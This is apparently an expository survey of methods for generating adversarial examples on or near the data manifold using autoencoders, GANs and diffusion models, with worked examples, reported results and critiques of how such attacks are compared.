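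Zhao and colleagues note that VAEs tend to produce blurrier images than GANs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, combine the two designs into a VAE-GAN, a VAE with a discriminator that penalises decoded images that look artificial.

An attack can also use an autoencoder without searching over latent codes. ManiGen searches for a small pixel change that makes the autoencoder's reconstruction very different from that of the original image. Liu and colleagues describe this as searching along the manifold, but the search can return images that the decoder would never output.

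### The general search

If z is the code of an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a change ζ to the code that solves

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖₂ ≤ η

Here dec is the decoder, L is the classifier's loss and η is the limit on the change to the code. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Encode x to obtain z, and choose a small random ζ.
2. Decode z + ζ and compute the classifier's loss on the resulting image.
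3. Backpropagate the loss through the classifier and the decoder, and move ζ in the direction that raises it.
4. If ζ is now longer than η, shrink it back to length η.
5. Keep the decoded image if the classifier's label has changed. Otherwise return to step 2.

This is projected gradient descent on latent codes instead of pixels. Stutz and colleagues used a limit of η = 0.3 and at most 40 steps in the L2 version of their attack.

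The linear classifier from the previous section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and input (3, 1), shows how the restriction works. Suppose a decoder turns a single number z into the point (3z, z). Its manifold is then a straight line, and the input has the code z = 1. The score of a decoded point is 13z − 5, which reaches zero at z = 5/13 (about 0.385). The search must change the code by 0.615, so it fails with η = 0.5 and succeeds with η = 0.7. The boundary point is (1.15, 0.38), at an L2 distance of 1.95 from the input. Without the decoder, the smallest perturbation had a size of 1.6. An on-manifold search can never find a perturbation smaller in pixel distance than the true minimum, because it chooses from fewer images.

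A limit η on changes to the code does not correspond to a fixed limit on changes to the pixels. A decoder that turned z into (30z, 10z) would output the same points, but moving between any two of them would take a change to the code ten times smaller. Training with a standard normal distribution fixes the overall scale of the codes, but not how quickly the image changes around any one of them. The same η might slightly thicken a stroke in one digit and turn another digit into a different one. Values of η from different models are therefore not directly comparable.

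Class-specific decoders, such as the separate VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues, guard against such changes of class, but each decoder needs some tuning. On a set of handwritten digits, the best weight for the reconstruction error ranged from 2.25 for "8" to 5.6 for "1". A class-conditional generator covers all the classes with a single network, and the attacker fixes the class input and changes only the latent code. Neither approach guarantees that a particular image's true label is the intended one.

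### Zhao and colleagues: searching without gradients

Zhao and colleagues had no class labels to train on, and they assumed black-box access. They first trained a GAN on unlabelled images and then trained an inverter network I to supply the missing step from image to code. The inverter minimises

the average of ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ over real images x, plus λ times the average difference between z and I(G(z)) over random codes z

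The term with real images makes the generator reproduce an image from its inferred code. The term with random codes makes the inverter recover the code behind a generated image, which keeps the inverter's outputs close to the normal distribution used for the generator's input codes.

The attack first samples random codes from a thin shell around I(x). If none of the decoded images changes the label, it moves outwards to the next shell. If any do, it returns the one whose code is closest to I(x). For images, each shell was 0.01 wide, and the attack drew 5,000 samples from it. A second version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, and gave similar results about four times faster.

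Sampling finds an upper bound on the smallest change to the code, just as a gradient attack finds an upper bound on the smallest change to the pixels. Sampling also works on classifiers without gradients. Zhao and colleagues used it to attack a random forest, which combines the votes of several decision trees and has no gradient for FGSM to use.

The basic search can require many queries. Against LeNet, a small neural network for digits, the average distance was 1.61, so at 5,000 samples per 0.01 of distance, the search would need about 800,000 queries. The sentence experiments used 100 samples per shell and ended at average distances between 0.12 and 0.26, which comes to only a few thousand queries.

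On MNIST, the altered digits showed which strokes a classifier relied on. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a "5" made LeNet classify it as a "3". Zhao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that distinguished photographs of churches from photographs of towers. To change its answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. Some of these changes may have made "tower" the correct label. The classifier's test accuracy was also only 71.3% on two equally large classes.

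For sentences, the search changed a latent code of 100 numbers. The generator turned this code into the internal code of a text autoencoder, whose decoder produced the sentence. The task was textual entailment, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence said that a man is grilling, changing the second from "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog" changed one classifier's answer from contradiction to entailment. The method also found English sentences that Google Translate, as of October 2017, translated into German with a verb missing.

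Zhao and colleagues propose the distance between codes as a measure of robustness that needs no labelled data. More accurate classifiers did require larger changes:

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 |
| Entailment | Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 |
| Entailment | LSTM, a recurrent network | 69.60% | 0.14 |
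| Entailment | TreeLSTM, which also uses the grammar of the sentence | 89.04% | 0.26 |

The same relationship held across 80 digit classifiers that differed in size and training, so the distance tracks accuracy on ordinary test data. But a measure of robustness would be most useful where accuracy doesn't predict robustness.

Their human evaluation was a small pilot study. For 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question, people judged 88% of the images made against the random forest to look handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against LeNet. People also found the latent-space changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time. For 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question, people rated 86% of the sentences made against the LSTM as grammatical and 81% as similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%.

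Quality fell in both tasks when the classifier was more accurate, as expected if the search had to move further from the original. Zhao and colleagues did not ask people for the true label. The attack compares the classifier's new prediction with its old one and assumes that a small change to the code preserves the class. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some results looked as if they belonged to another class, and note that FGSM has the same problem when ε is large.

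### Song and colleagues: building images from random codes

Song and colleagues start from a random code z⁰ instead of an existing image, so they need no encoder or inverter. They use an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator g(z, y) takes a class y along with the code. During training, an additional classifier c checks whether each generated image belongs to the class that the generator was asked for. To make an image of class y_source that the attacked classifier f labels y_target, they minimise a loss with three terms, L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂:

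- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)) falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong label.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) penalises each of the m numbers in the code that moves more than ε from its starting value.
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)) falls as the GAN's own classifier becomes more confident in the intended class.

L₁ is a soft version of the limit η. It also adds variety, because different random starts would otherwise tend to lead to the same image for each class. L₂ helps only if c and f make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. They set its weight λ₂ to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so only the generator's class input and the closeness to z⁰ kept those digits in the intended class. An untargeted attack replaces L₀ with a term that any wrong label satisfies.

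The attack can also add noise to the generated image, which becomes g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ). The search adjusts τ together with z, and tanh keeps every pixel change below ε_attack. This limit was 0.03 for photographs and 0.3 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, so the noise on digits could be plainly visible. Song and colleagues point out that this version includes ordinary perturbation attacks as a special case. If the generator only looks up test images by their position z in a list, and z is held fixed, the search optimises only the noise, and its objective is similar to that of FGSM or PGD.

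The search restarts from new random codes until the classifier f makes the intended mistake, so every image it returns fools f. The success rate is therefore the share of images to which a majority of the five crowd workers gave the intended class. To check the procedure, Song and colleagues had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. The workers agreed less on the adversarial images, with all five giving the same label in roughly half of cases, depending on the dataset.

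#### Certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, the first by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the second by Kolter and Wong. The certificates prove that no perturbation with an L-infinity size of up to 0.1 can raise the error above 35.0% for the first classifier or 5.8% for the second. For each classifier, the search produced 1,000 misclassified images of every digit. People gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second.

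The certificate limits the share of dataset images that a small perturbation could cause the classifier to misclassify. The 88.8% figure is the share of already misclassified images that people found legitimate, so these figures don't show error rates above the certified ones. The experiment does show that there are thousands of clear digits that a certified classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues state that this does not break the defence, because their attack falls under a different threat model. The certificates cover only images close to those in the dataset, and they remain valid for those images.

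Acceptance rates also varied widely between digits. For "1", people accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images, compared with more than 96% for "8". The generator's class input was therefore a poor substitute for a human label on images of "1".

A perturbation attack can reach similar success rates against these classifiers if it makes larger changes to the images. PGD needed an ε of 0.31 to fool Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier on 86.0% of images, and 0.2 to fool Kolter and Wong's on 83.5%. Song and colleagues then showed people an adversarial digit beside a genuine one and asked them to pick out the adversarial digit. People identified the PGD images 92.9% of the time for the first classifier and 87.6% for the second, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated images. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot, but people still recognised them as synthetic more often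 than the 50% expected from guessing.

#### Adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues also tested three classifiers adversarially trained on small perturbations. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers, and CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to label faces as male or female.

| Dataset | Success of PGD | Success of latent search | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
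| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column is only a rough reference, because PGD had to alter given images within a small limit, while the latent search could keep trying new codes until one worked.

Most of the resulting digits did not fool other classifiers. Song and colleagues took the human-confirmed images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network and tested them on a network with the same architecture but ordinary training. It labelled 95.1% of them correctly, which suggests that most of the digits were not ambiguous and that the search had found weaknesses specific to the network it attacked. With added noise, the figure fell to 78.3%.

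#### Why a flipped label might be the classifier's fault

When f disagrees with the generator's class input, either f has misclassified the image or the generator has produced an image of the wrong class. Song and colleagues give a theoretical argument that f is more likely to be wrong. For a linear function with random, independent and bounded weights, they prove a bound on how far a small input change can move the average output. The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so the generator should be more stable.

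The paper describes its assumptions as strong and does not prove the result for non-linear networks. The human labels are better evidence than the theorem, because trained weights are not independent and a small average change across all pixels can still close the loop of a digit.

### Searching over named attributes

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) searches over attributes such as eyeglasses, age or skin tone, instead of an ordinary latent code, whose numbers have no set meaning. It mainly uses Fader Networks, autoencoders that receive the attribute as a separate number. A discriminator is trained to predict the attribute from the code, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail, so the decoder must get the attribute from the separate number. The attacker can change this number to add or remove glasses while the code preserves the rest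 of the face. The attack backpropagates a version of Carlini and Wagner's penalty through the classifier and the decoder, and adjusts only the attribute numbers.

The target classifier labelled CelebA faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. Changing a single attribute reduced accuracy on 500 test faces to 52% for eyeglasses, 35% for age, and 14% for nose shape. Using a single Fader Network to change three attributes at once reduced it to between 1% and 3%. In a synthetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the attacker gained more dimensions to search.

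Joshi and colleagues compared their gradient search with random search and got mixed results. For each face, the random search drew ten attribute settings and kept the most damaging one. In seven of the eight Fader Network tests, this left accuracy at 81% or higher, well above its level under the gradient search. But with five adjustable attributes in AttGAN, another attribute editor, the random search reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient search reduced it only to 70.4%. The gradient search had clearly missed many errors within its own search space.

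Attributes are also hard to separate. A model trained on celebrity photographs may change several features when the goal is to change one. Changing some attributes, such as moustaches and eyebrows, could also affect how a person would label the face, so a drop in the classifier's accuracy does not by itself show that the true labels stayed the same.

### Training a generator to produce only mistakes

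All the searches above look for a new code for each example. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) changes the generator instead. It trains a class-conditional GAN on ordinary images, copies the generator, and retrains the copy until the attacked classifier mislabels its images. A second loss term penalises the L2 distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same code and class, with a small amount of random noise added to the latter. This is again a pixel norm, but it measures the distance to a generated image instead of a real one.

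Once trained, the copy needs neither a search nor the classifier. It made 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' method took at least two and a half minutes. On 16 MNIST classifiers, with and without adversarial training, its success rate ranged from 90.0% to 99.9%, compared with 43.6% to 87.8% for Song and colleagues' method.

A retrained copy of the generator is faster than a search over codes, but its images are less closely tied to the manifold. A search can return only images that the original generator could make, whereas retraining changes what the generator makes. Wang and colleagues prove that the copy's distribution approaches the original's as the distance between their images shrinks to zero. At zero distance, though, the copy would be the original generator again and would no longer fool the classifier reliably. How far the two distributions differ at a distance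 that does fool the classifier has to be measured. Wang and colleagues' evidence for realism is a set of sample images, some of which they mark as unrealistic, and a two-dimensional plot in which the classes stay separate.

### Where the generative model falls short

#### Imperfect reconstruction

Encoding an image and decoding it again rarely returns exactly the same image, so the difference between an original and its adversarial version includes reconstruction error as well as the change made by the search. An evaluation can check whether this error alone causes the mislabeling by classifying the plain reconstruction first. If the classifier already mislabels it, the attack has found a flaw in the autoencoder's output and provides little evidence about the search direction. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's code for each image, with the generator held fixed, improved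 their examples.

Joshi and colleagues conclude from their random draws that reconstruction error hardly affects their classifier. The results for single-attribute Fader Networks support this, since the classifier still labelled at least 89% of faces correctly under the worst of ten random settings. The AttGAN results do not, because accuracy under random settings was already down to 32.8% or 40.4%, and either the attributes or the reconstruction could be responsible.

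Reconstruction error is easier to see in more complex images. Stutz and colleagues report sharp, realistic samples for letters and digits but a visible discrepancy for clothing and faces. They call this discrepancy the "cost" of approximating the manifold. Song and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by starting from random codes, but the resulting images are not variations on particular real images.

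#### Missing kinds of images

A generator may also fail to produce some kinds of images in the data. In the extreme case, known as mode collapse, it produces only a few kinds. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of their networks carefully to avoid collapse, and they mention doubts about whether GANs learn the full distribution of their training data.

A search of a generator's latent space cannot reveal which natural images the generator fails to produce. If a generator never draws a "7" with a bar through it, searching its codes will not find a classifier's mistakes on barred sevens, however long the search runs. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust, even on natural images alone. Zhao and colleagues expected that their method could use better generative models as they appeared, and later attacks have used diffusion models.

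#### Improbable codes

Even a good generator produces poor images from codes unlike those used in training. An attack can easily end up with such codes, because the classifier's gradient does not reflect how probable a code is. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) demonstrated this in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, where they used a GAN to search for company logos that traffic-sign detectors would misclassify as signs. When they optimised only for misclassification, the logos looked artificial.

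They then added a penalty based on the mean μ and variance σ² of the numbers in the code:

log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares a normal distribution with that mean and variance to the standard normal distribution, and it is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If a search doubled every number in a typical code, σ would rise to 2 and the penalty to 0.81. With the penalty, Kotuliak and colleagues judged the adversarial logos to look as natural as the GAN's ordinary ones. The search succeeded in 67% and 76% of attempts against two of the detectors and in 5% against a third.

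The penalty depends only on a code's mean and variance, so it misses some improbable codes. A code in which half the numbers are 1 and the other half are −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it incurs no penalty, although a random draw would essentially never produce it. A limit on the distance from a typical code, such as η or Song and colleagues' L₁, guards against improbable codes more directly. Zhao and colleagues' widening search has no such limit, so if the classifier resists nearby changes, the search moves towards codes that the generator may handle badly.

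## How do diffusion models produce adversarial images?

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. An attacker can intervene at every step, whereas a GAN turns a code into an image in a single pass, so an attacker can intervene only at the code. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, argue that attacking a diffusion model produces better images because the attacker can spread the effect over many changes, each too small to notice. An attack on a GAN makes one strong change to the code, which can spoil the image.

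### Adding noise and removing it

Training relies on a forward process that gradually turns a real image x₀ into noise. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds normally distributed noise with variance βₜ:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · noise

All the steps up to t can be combined into one:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors 1 − β up to step t. As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When ᾱₜ is 0.64, for example, a pixel with the value 1 and a noise draw of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

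A network learns to predict ε from xₜ by minimising the squared error. Solving the formula above for x₀ and substituting the predicted ε gives an estimate of the clean image. If the network predicts 0.4 in the example, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 1.075.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to compute a mean μ for the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁, then draws xₜ₋₁ from a normal distribution with that mean and a small variance σₜ². A faster variant, DDIM, can skip steps and adds no new noise, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run these steps on the latent codes of a VAE, then decode the final code into an image.

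A class name or text prompt can steer the noise prediction. In classifier-free guidance, the model predicts the noise with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Attackers use this guidance to keep an image in its intended class.

### Adding the classifier's gradient

Classifier guidance was developed to make diffusion models draw a requested class. An attacker uses the same technique with a wrong label yₐ, which changes the mean of each step to

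μ̂ = μ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(yₐ | x)

- μ is the mean that the denoiser would use on its own. It leads towards images that resemble the training data, or those of one class if there is a prompt.
- ∇ log p_f(yₐ | x) is the direction that most quickly raises the attacked classifier's log-probability for the wrong label.
- σₜ² makes the shift larger in steps that allow more random variation and smaller near the end, when few steps remain to repair any damage.
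- s is the guidance strength, which the attacker chooses.

The formula comes from multiplying two probabilities. The logarithm of the denoiser's normal distribution is −‖x − μ‖²/(2σₜ²) plus a constant. Adding s times the classifier's log-probability, treated as linear, moves the peak from μ to μ̂. Each guided step therefore favours images that are probable under the diffusion model and likely to receive the wrong label.

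Suppose images of one class vary with a variance of 1 along the data manifold and 0.01 in a direction off it, and the classifier's gradient is 1 in both directions. Sampling exactly from the product would then shift the average image by s along the manifold and s/100 off it. Guidance therefore limits off-manifold changes but doesn't eliminate them, and doubling s doubles both shifts.

The linear classifier from the earlier sections, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, shows how the gradient and the denoiser can work against each other. The data lie on the line (3z, z), and the attack starts at (3, 1) with a score of 8. In each round, a gradient step of length 1 lowers the score by 5, and an idealised denoiser then moves the result to the nearest point on the line.

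| Round | Score after the gradient step | Score after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.62 |
| 2 | −0.38 | 1.24 |
| 3 | −3.76 | −2.14 |

The gradient step flips the label in round 2, but denoising flips it back. The label stays flipped after denoising only in round 3. If the gradient were at right angles to the line, denoising would cancel every step completely. This tendency to undo perturbations is also why diffusion models can be used for purification.

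In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observed the same pull in a two-dimensional example with three classes, for which the ideal noise prediction can be calculated exactly. An attack that added estimated gradient steps fooled the classifier in only 10 of 100 runs, because each denoising step drew the sample back towards its original class. When they also steered the denoiser towards the classifier's second-choice class, the attack succeeded every time, though a sample steered this way may really belong to that second class.

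They found a similar trade-off on photographs when the steering came from the diffusion model's own class prompt rather than the classifier's gradient. Stronger steering fooled classifiers more often but lowered image quality, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Without this steering, their attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 21.3%, with an FID of 59.4. A steering strength of 1.5 reduced accuracy to 14.6% and raised the FID to 62.8, and a strength of 2.5 reduced accuracy to 11.7% and raised the FID to 67.5.

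### Sampling from noise

AdvDiff creates new images without starting from a photograph. It uses an already trained diffusion model and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw random noise, and choose a true class y and a wrong label yₐ.
2. Take a denoising step with classifier-free guidance towards y.
3. Shift the result towards yₐ with the classifier's gradient, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is finished.
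4. Keep the image if the classifier labels it yₐ.
5. Compute the gradient on the finished image, add it to the starting noise, and run the process again.

Step 5 helps because the gradient in step 3 comes from a half-finished, noisy image, but the classifier's final decision depends on the finished one. AdvDiffuser, another attack, adds PGD-style steps during denoising instead. Dai and colleagues argue that such steps disturb the sampling process and lower image quality. They also expect AdvDiff to produce very few images of the wrong class, but their theory assumes that the diffusion model has learned the true distribution of each class.

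*NatADiff* (2025) also starts from noise, but its prompt names both the true class and the wrong one. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as combining this prompt with classifier guidance and "time-travel" sampling, which adds noise back and repeats part of the denoising. Naming both classes leads the search towards images near the boundary between them, and may also produce images that people would find ambiguous.

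*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". Its method is meant to correct the mismatch between noisy and finished images. Before each gradient step, it jumps ahead in up to four large denoising steps to get a rough version of the finished image and computes the classifier's loss on that. It also runs an unattacked generation alongside and limits how much the two can differ.

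In one test, the look-ahead raised the attack success rate on other classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1%, but also increased the time per image from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds. Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a generator of three-dimensional objects and reported a success rate of 92.2%. However, the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the ordinary objects from that generator, and the success rate is calculated relative to those.

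### Changing the text embedding

A text-conditioned model converts its prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. SD-NAE alters the embedding of the class name in Stable Diffusion's prompt. It generates an image, computes the classifier's loss on that image, and backpropagates through the denoising steps to update the embedding. The denoiser then runs as usual, but with the altered embedding.

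If the embedding changes too much, the diffusion model may no longer generate the intended object. Hu and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether such a search has fooled the classifier or the diffusion model. They found that SD-NAE's images sometimes did not match the instruction.

They compared several attacks by transfer, making adversarial examples with the gradient of one classifier, the surrogate, and testing them on others. For each adversarial image, they also generated a matching image without the attack. They counted a success only if the classifier labelled the matching image correctly, so that the generator's own failures didn't count as successful attacks. They measured the perceptual difference between the two images with LPIPS, which is computed by a neural network.

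| Attack | Transfer success, ResNet-50 surrogate | Transfer success, ConvNeXt surrogate | LPIPS, ResNet-50 surrogate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a pixel-space attack | 41.5% | 44.9% | 0.201 | 1.4 |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 44.4% | 0.046 | 19.6 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 67.3% | 0.457 | 24.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | 75.8% | 0.031 | 7.3 |

AdvDiff barely changed the images in the ResNet-50 test. With ConvNeXt, its LPIPS rose to 0.471 and its success rate also rose, so a single LPIPS figure for the attack would be misleading. SD-NAE made some of the largest changes, which is expected because it rewrites the description of the whole image.

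Many of these mistakes confused closely related classes, such as two species of shark. In a second task, Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's prediction fell outside a broader category. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, SD-NAE's success rate fell to 36.1%, while their own method's was 57.4%. The prompts also differed between the tasks, so the stricter requirement may not be the only cause of the drop.

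### Starting from a real photograph

To alter an existing photograph, an attacker first needs noise that the diffusion model will turn back into it. Running the deterministic DDIM steps in reverse gives an approximate answer. Attacks usually run only part of the way back, because early denoising steps set the layout of an image and later ones fill in the details. A typical search works as follows:

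1. Encode the photograph and run DDIM backwards for τ steps to get a partly noisy code.
2. Add a small change δ to the code.
3. Denoise for τ steps and decode the image.
4. Compute the surrogate's loss, backpropagate it through the decoder and all τ steps, and update δ.

In this search, DiffAttack also tries to disrupt the attention that links regions of the image to words in the prompt, while preserving the links within the image that maintain its structure. ACA restricts the search less, so the image can change substantially. In Chen and colleagues' examples, it added an extra aircraft to one photograph and redrew the surroundings of a van in another. In their tests, ACA left other classifiers with an average accuracy of 38.6%, only slightly below the 39.4% for DiffAttack, and took about six times as long.

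Backpropagating through τ steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of each one, so memory use grows with τ. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid this by making every step reversible. They keep two copies of the code, x and y, and update each with a noise prediction computed from the other:

u = a·x + b·ε(y), then v = a·y + b·ε(u)

Given u and v, the attacker can recover y as (v − b·ε(u))/a, and then x as (u − b·ε(y))/a. A further mixing step, also reversible, combines the two copies. The search can therefore recompute earlier codes during backpropagation instead of storing them. This design reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, and the average success rate barely changed (67.1% to 67.3%).

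IDATA also restricts δ to the low-frequency part of the code, which holds broad shapes rather than fine texture. In Pan and colleagues' ablation, adding this restriction to the reversible version reduced LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, but also reduced the success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. These results support their claim that the restriction improves appearance, but not their claim that it improves transfer.

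They tested the full method on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PI-FGSM is a pixel-space gradient attack designed for transfer.

| Classifier attacked | PI-FGSM | DiffAttack | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 100% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.0% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 71.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 27.5% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 62.2% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 22.5% | 56.2% | 54.9% | 59.3% |
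| Average of ten other classifiers | 48.7% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 62.7% |

The gradient attack was the most successful against the classifier whose gradient it used and against Inception-v3, which, like ResNet-50, is an older convolutional network. The diffusion attacks did much better on newer designs. The choice among diffusion attacks mattered far less, since their average success rates differed by only about two percentage points. All these rates appear to include images that the classifiers mislabelled even before modification, which averaged 10.6% of the photographs.

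### Alternating pixel steps with denoising

Diff-PGD belongs partly to each family. It takes an ordinary PGD step on the pixels and limits the total change from the original. It then adds some noise to the image, denoises it, and uses the classifier's loss on the result to choose the next pixel step. This resembles the three-round example above, although a real denoiser moves an image only approximately towards the manifold. Denoising can push some pixels past the limit, so the attacker must also check the final, denoised image.

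To save memory, the attack approximates the gradient instead of backpropagating through every denoising step. Hu and colleagues note that an exact gradient uses more memory and can exploit weaknesses in the denoiser, producing an image that no longer shows the intended object. They say an approximate gradient avoids much of that risk but can point in different directions at different noise levels, so later steps may undo the progress of earlier ones.

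### Attacking without the classifier's gradient

Most diffusion attacks on black-box classifiers rely on transfer, so they get no information from the target classifier. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the target's output probabilities. Their method inverts a photograph into a code over the last 5 of 20 DDIM steps and attacks the code after each denoising step. The most effective version adds small random changes to the code, measures how each one affects the wrong label's probability, and estimates a gradient from the results. An attack uses at most 360 queries, with 60 at the start and 60 after each of the 5 steps.

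Attacking at every step worked better than using all the queries on the starting noise. On ResNet-50, it reduced accuracy to 21.8% rather than 34.5% and took 6.4 seconds per image rather than 39.8. Most of the time saved comes from checking partly denoised codes directly, without completing the remaining steps for every query.

Chen and colleagues also searched for a tightly limited change to the prompt embedding. This attack alone was much weaker than the attack on the code alone, leaving ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 67.9% rather than 20.8%. Combining the two attacks reduced its accuracy to 13.9%.

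The comparison below covers eleven ImageNet classifiers, which averaged 89.4% accuracy on the original photographs. S²I-FGSM is another gradient attack designed for transfer, and APA-GC is a diffusion attack that combines gradients from several denoising steps.

| Attack | Information from the attacked classifier | Average accuracy left | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | None | 44.3% | 94.0 | 0.09 |
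| S²I-FGSM | None | 41.9% | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| DiffAttack | None | 39.4% | 65.4 | 18.3 |
| ACA | None | 38.6% | 64.8 | 115.3 |
| NatADiff | None | 34.3% | 66.1 | 90.3 |
| APA-GC | None | 17.7% | 72.0 | 82.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, unsteered | 360 queries | 21.3% | 59.4 | 10.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, unsteered | 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 | 12.2 |

The low accuracy after 720 queries is partly due to the feedback those queries provide, so it does not prove that the search would beat APA-GC under equal access. Latent-HSJA, another attack that uses queries, did worse despite receiving 7,200 of them. It receives only the predicted label and moves an image along the classifier's boundary towards the original. ResNet-50 still labelled 45.2% of the resulting images correctly, because many were so close to the boundary that saving them as 8-bit files restored the original label.

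Adversarial training gave little protection against the query attack. Four adversarially trained classifiers had an average accuracy of 83.2% on the original photographs and 9.6% after 720 queries per image.

### Comparing attacks under different limits

Many of these comparisons tightly limit how much the gradient attack can change each pixel but set no such limit for the diffusion attack. Dai and colleagues limited their gradient baselines to an L-infinity change of 8/255, while AdvDiff could generate any image. They acknowledge that a clear comparison between the two is "not applicable", because only the perturbed images have originals to take their labels from.

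Chen and colleagues limit how much the code changes at each step but not how much the pixels of the final image change. For the 360-query attack, their reported peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, corresponds to a typical change of about 17/255 per pixel. A gradient attack with a limit of 8/255 could not change any pixel by that much.

Only part of this change comes from the attack. The weakest version of the method, which changes one number in the code at a time, left average accuracy at 79.6%, yet its images still differed from the originals by about 15/255 per pixel, probably mostly because the photograph was encoded, inverted and decoded. A limit of 8/255 would reject many of these images before the attack changed them, so applying the same pixel limit to both methods would not make the comparison fair.

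Removing the limit on perturbation size from the gradient attack would not help either, because the attack could then change the image's true label. Diffusion attacks rely on the generative model and the prompt to preserve the true label, but these do not guarantee it.

A comparison under unequal limits can still show that a classifier, even one trained to resist changes within a pixel limit, makes mistakes on images outside that limit. But because the two methods searched different sets of images, the comparison cannot show that searching with a diffusion model is more effective than following pixel gradients.

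Comparing attacks at a similar perceptual distance is more informative. In Pan and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PI-FGSM had an LPIPS of 0.136 and IDATA had 0.133, so IDATA's 14-percentage-point advantage in average transfer success did not come from a larger change on that measure. But they ran the gradient attacks at their default settings and did not vary the pixel limit. Hu and colleagues plotted success against LPIPS at several limits for their own method, though they found it hard to match the distortion of the other attacks.

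LPIPS and FID are computed by neural networks, which an attack might also mislead. Hu and colleagues avoided FID as a main measure for this reason. Human ratings don't have this problem. When Fazlija and colleagues collected them, images from all three diffusion-based attacks they tested failed to pass as unmodified photographs.

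## Do the smallest perturbations leave the data manifold?

Suppose all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0 and the true label is the sign of x₁. A linear classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ makes no mistakes on this line, because the score equals x₁ there. From the point (2, 0), a search along the line reaches the classifier's boundary at a distance of 2. A search that can leave the line reaches it at a distance of only 2/√101, or about 0.2. The smallest perturbation is (−0.02, −0.198), which is almost perpendicular to the line, at an angle of 84°.

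This classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples because its prediction and the true label change at the same point on the line. It still has adversarial examples about 0.2 away from (2, 0), if people would label a point slightly off the line by its x₁ value.

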